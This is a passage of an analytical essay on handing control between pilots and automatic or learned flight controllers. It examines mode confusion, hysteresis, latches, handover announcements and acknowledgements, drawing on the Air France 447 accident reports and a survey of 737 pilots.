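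The claim that pilots miss such changes comes from the survey, the simulator study and accident reports. But the 737's flight management system has many modes with abbreviated names, while authority has only two values, so a large, simple display of who is flying would be much easier to read than a line of mode names. However, the surveyed pilots were dealing with occasional changes, and nobody could keep checking a display that changed 160 times a minute.

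A pilot who misses a change of authority doesn't always stay mistaken, because there are other clues. For example, a stick that has no effect on the aircraft soon feels wrong. However, six participants in Rowan's experiments kept moving the joystick during automatic control, so people may not always notice such clues.

Very fast chatter might cause less mode confusion than slower switching. If authority changes several times a second, the pilot will probably realise that something is wrong and turn the controller off. The pilot is confused but has no firm belief about who is flying. If each turn lasts ten seconds, the pilot has time to form one and then miss the change that makes it false. This is conjecture, but if it is right, slowing the switching could replace one problem with another.

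The last premise is the easiest to accept. If the pilot thinks the controller is flying and the controller has deferred to the pilot, nobody is steering. Even a few seconds of this would matter close to the ground.

The argument is plausible, but it relies on an analogy when applied to rapid changes of authority. The autopilot on flight 447 never took control back by itself, and neither did the autopilots in the 13 similar cases. The driving experiments with repeated takeovers don't settle the question either, because control changed far less often than it would during handover chatter. Researchers could test the argument directly by having pilots fly simulated approaches with different switching rules. They would pause the simulator at random moments, hide the displays and ask the pilots who had control. The share of wrong answers at each switching rate would measure the confusion.

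### The memory that hysteresis hides

The usual remedies for chatter make it harder to tell from the score who has control. With a single threshold, the score alone shows whether the human or the machine is flying, but inside a hysteresis band from 0.80 to 0.90 it doesn't.

Comparing the state machines shows this quickly. Suppose the cockpit displays only the score, and the pilot believes the controller flies whenever the score is at least 0.80. The table compares the real rule with the pilot's belief over a sequence of three scores.

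| Score | Who has authority | Who the pilot thinks has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Controller | Controller |
| 0.78 | Pilot | Pilot |
| 0.85 | Pilot | Controller |

By the third score, nobody is flying the aircraft. If the pilot instead believed that the controller needed a score above 0.90 at all times, a drop from 0.92 to 0.85 would lead the pilot to start steering while the controller still had authority.

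In the landing example, the score is inside this band 68% of the time. Because the band is centred on the average score, each party has authority for half of that time. A pilot who relied on the score and the 0.80 rule would therefore be wrong for about 34% of the approach, or 20 seconds out of 60.

This share doesn't depend on how fast the score changes. When the score changes slowly, the band leaves only about 8 switches a minute, but a pilot who judges by the score is still wrong for 20 seconds of each minute, because each false belief lasts longer. Lowering the handover threshold to 0.75 cuts this to about 6 seconds if the noise is independent, mainly because the pilot then has authority less often.

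Timers also make the next switch depend on history that the current score doesn't show. If the controller hands over after five low scores in a row, a score of 0.78 could be the first of the five or the last. During a five-second dwell time, a score of 0.95 has no effect until the timer expires. To predict the next switch, a pilot watching the score would need to know the rule, the recent scores and the time left on the timer.

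The comparison with a single threshold is a little unfair to hysteresis, because no pilot could follow a score that crosses the threshold 160 times a minute. The memory is also no longer hidden if the cockpit displays who has authority instead of the score. The score is then useful only for indicating whether a change is likely.

A latch is much easier to learn because the score no longer matters after the handover. The rule still depends on what happened earlier, but the pilot's mental model can match it exactly, so the pilot can be confused only about whether the handover has happened.

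### Announcing each handover

The simplest remedy is to announce each change of authority. A voice could say "you have control" when the machine hands over and "I have control" when it takes control back, and a light could show the same.

Announcing each handover can't work while authority is chattering, so the designer has to slow the switching first. At 160 switches a minute, there would be an announcement about every 0.4 seconds, which is too little time to say the words. With a band and more slowly changing scores, there would be one about every 7.5 seconds. With a latch, there would be at most one automatic handover to announce in the whole approach.

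Even a rare announcement can get lost among other sounds. On flight 447, 46 seconds passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of those seconds. The BEA says this saturated the cockpit's sound environment and doesn't rule out that the pilots never identified the stall warning. It also cites research that found people under heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear when the two seem to conflict.

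A controller is most likely to defer when something has gone wrong, so other alarms may well be sounding too. A handover announcement would therefore need its own visual signal near the centre of the pilot's view, and a higher priority than less urgent alarms.

### Requiring an acknowledgement

If the pilot must acknowledge a handover, the controller or an automatic backup keeps flying until the pilot does. This prevents the machine from giving up control without the pilot knowing. It also limits how fast authority can change. If every handover and return took the average of 2.7 seconds to acknowledge, there could be at most about 22 switches a minute. That is still far too many, so the rule also needs a band or a timer.

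The form of the acknowledgement matters because a button press doesn't show that the pilot has understood the message. More than 40 seconds after the autopilot disconnected on flight 447, one of the pilots pressed a lit button that cancels caution signals. BEA suggests that this may have been a reflex or an attempt to silence the altitude alarm. The button that would have silenced that alarm was next to it and unlit.

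A deliberate steering input is better evidence, because it at least shows that the pilot is ready to fly. But a startled pilot can make a deliberate input that is wrong. If the pilot doesn't respond, a failing controller can't safely carry on, so a system that requires acknowledgement also needs an automatic backup.

### Letting only the human return control

Once the A330's autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to re-engage it themselves, but the flight-director bars came back automatically. BEA recommended that EASA review the logic of the bars and consider requiring the pilots to switch them back on. The bars would then work like the autopilot, and pressing the button would prompt the pilots to check which mode was active.

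That benefit is a reasonable expectation, not an experimental result. The 13 earlier cases provide a rough test of whether pilots return control at the right time. The pilots reconnected the autopilot in seven of them, including two in which two speeds agreed with each other but were wrong at the time. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that leaving the decision to pilots doesn't make it safe. The pilots could see the same misleading speeds that the computers received, and the reappearing bars may have encouraged them to trust those speeds.

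Airbus's software therefore added a second condition. The pilot must ask for the autopilot, and the computers must find the airspeed reliable. Equivalently, a learned controller would regain control only after the pilot requested it and a check was passed, using sensors or software that don't share the controller's faults. Flip-Team also requires both parties to agree before control returns, but it doesn't check for shared faults.

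The extra check can also block a return that would have been safe, leaving the pilot to fly for longer than necessary. The A330 cases suggest that restricting only the function that has lost its data can limit this problem. In 12 of the 13 cases, alternate law stayed in force until the end of the flight, but the pilots in all 13 could use the autopilot again.

A refusal can also cause mode confusion. In the survey of 737 pilots, six reports described an approach mode that pilots couldn't leave when they needed to. One crew was following the landing guidance when air traffic control told them to stay level and turn. They selected the modes for holding altitude and heading, but neither would engage, and they eventually turned off all the automation. The problem is worse if a pilot presses a button to return control to the automatic controller and lets go of the stick, but the controller refuses.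 The refusal therefore needs a signal as clear as the one for a successful return, and the pilot should keep flying until the display confirms that the automatic controller has taken over.
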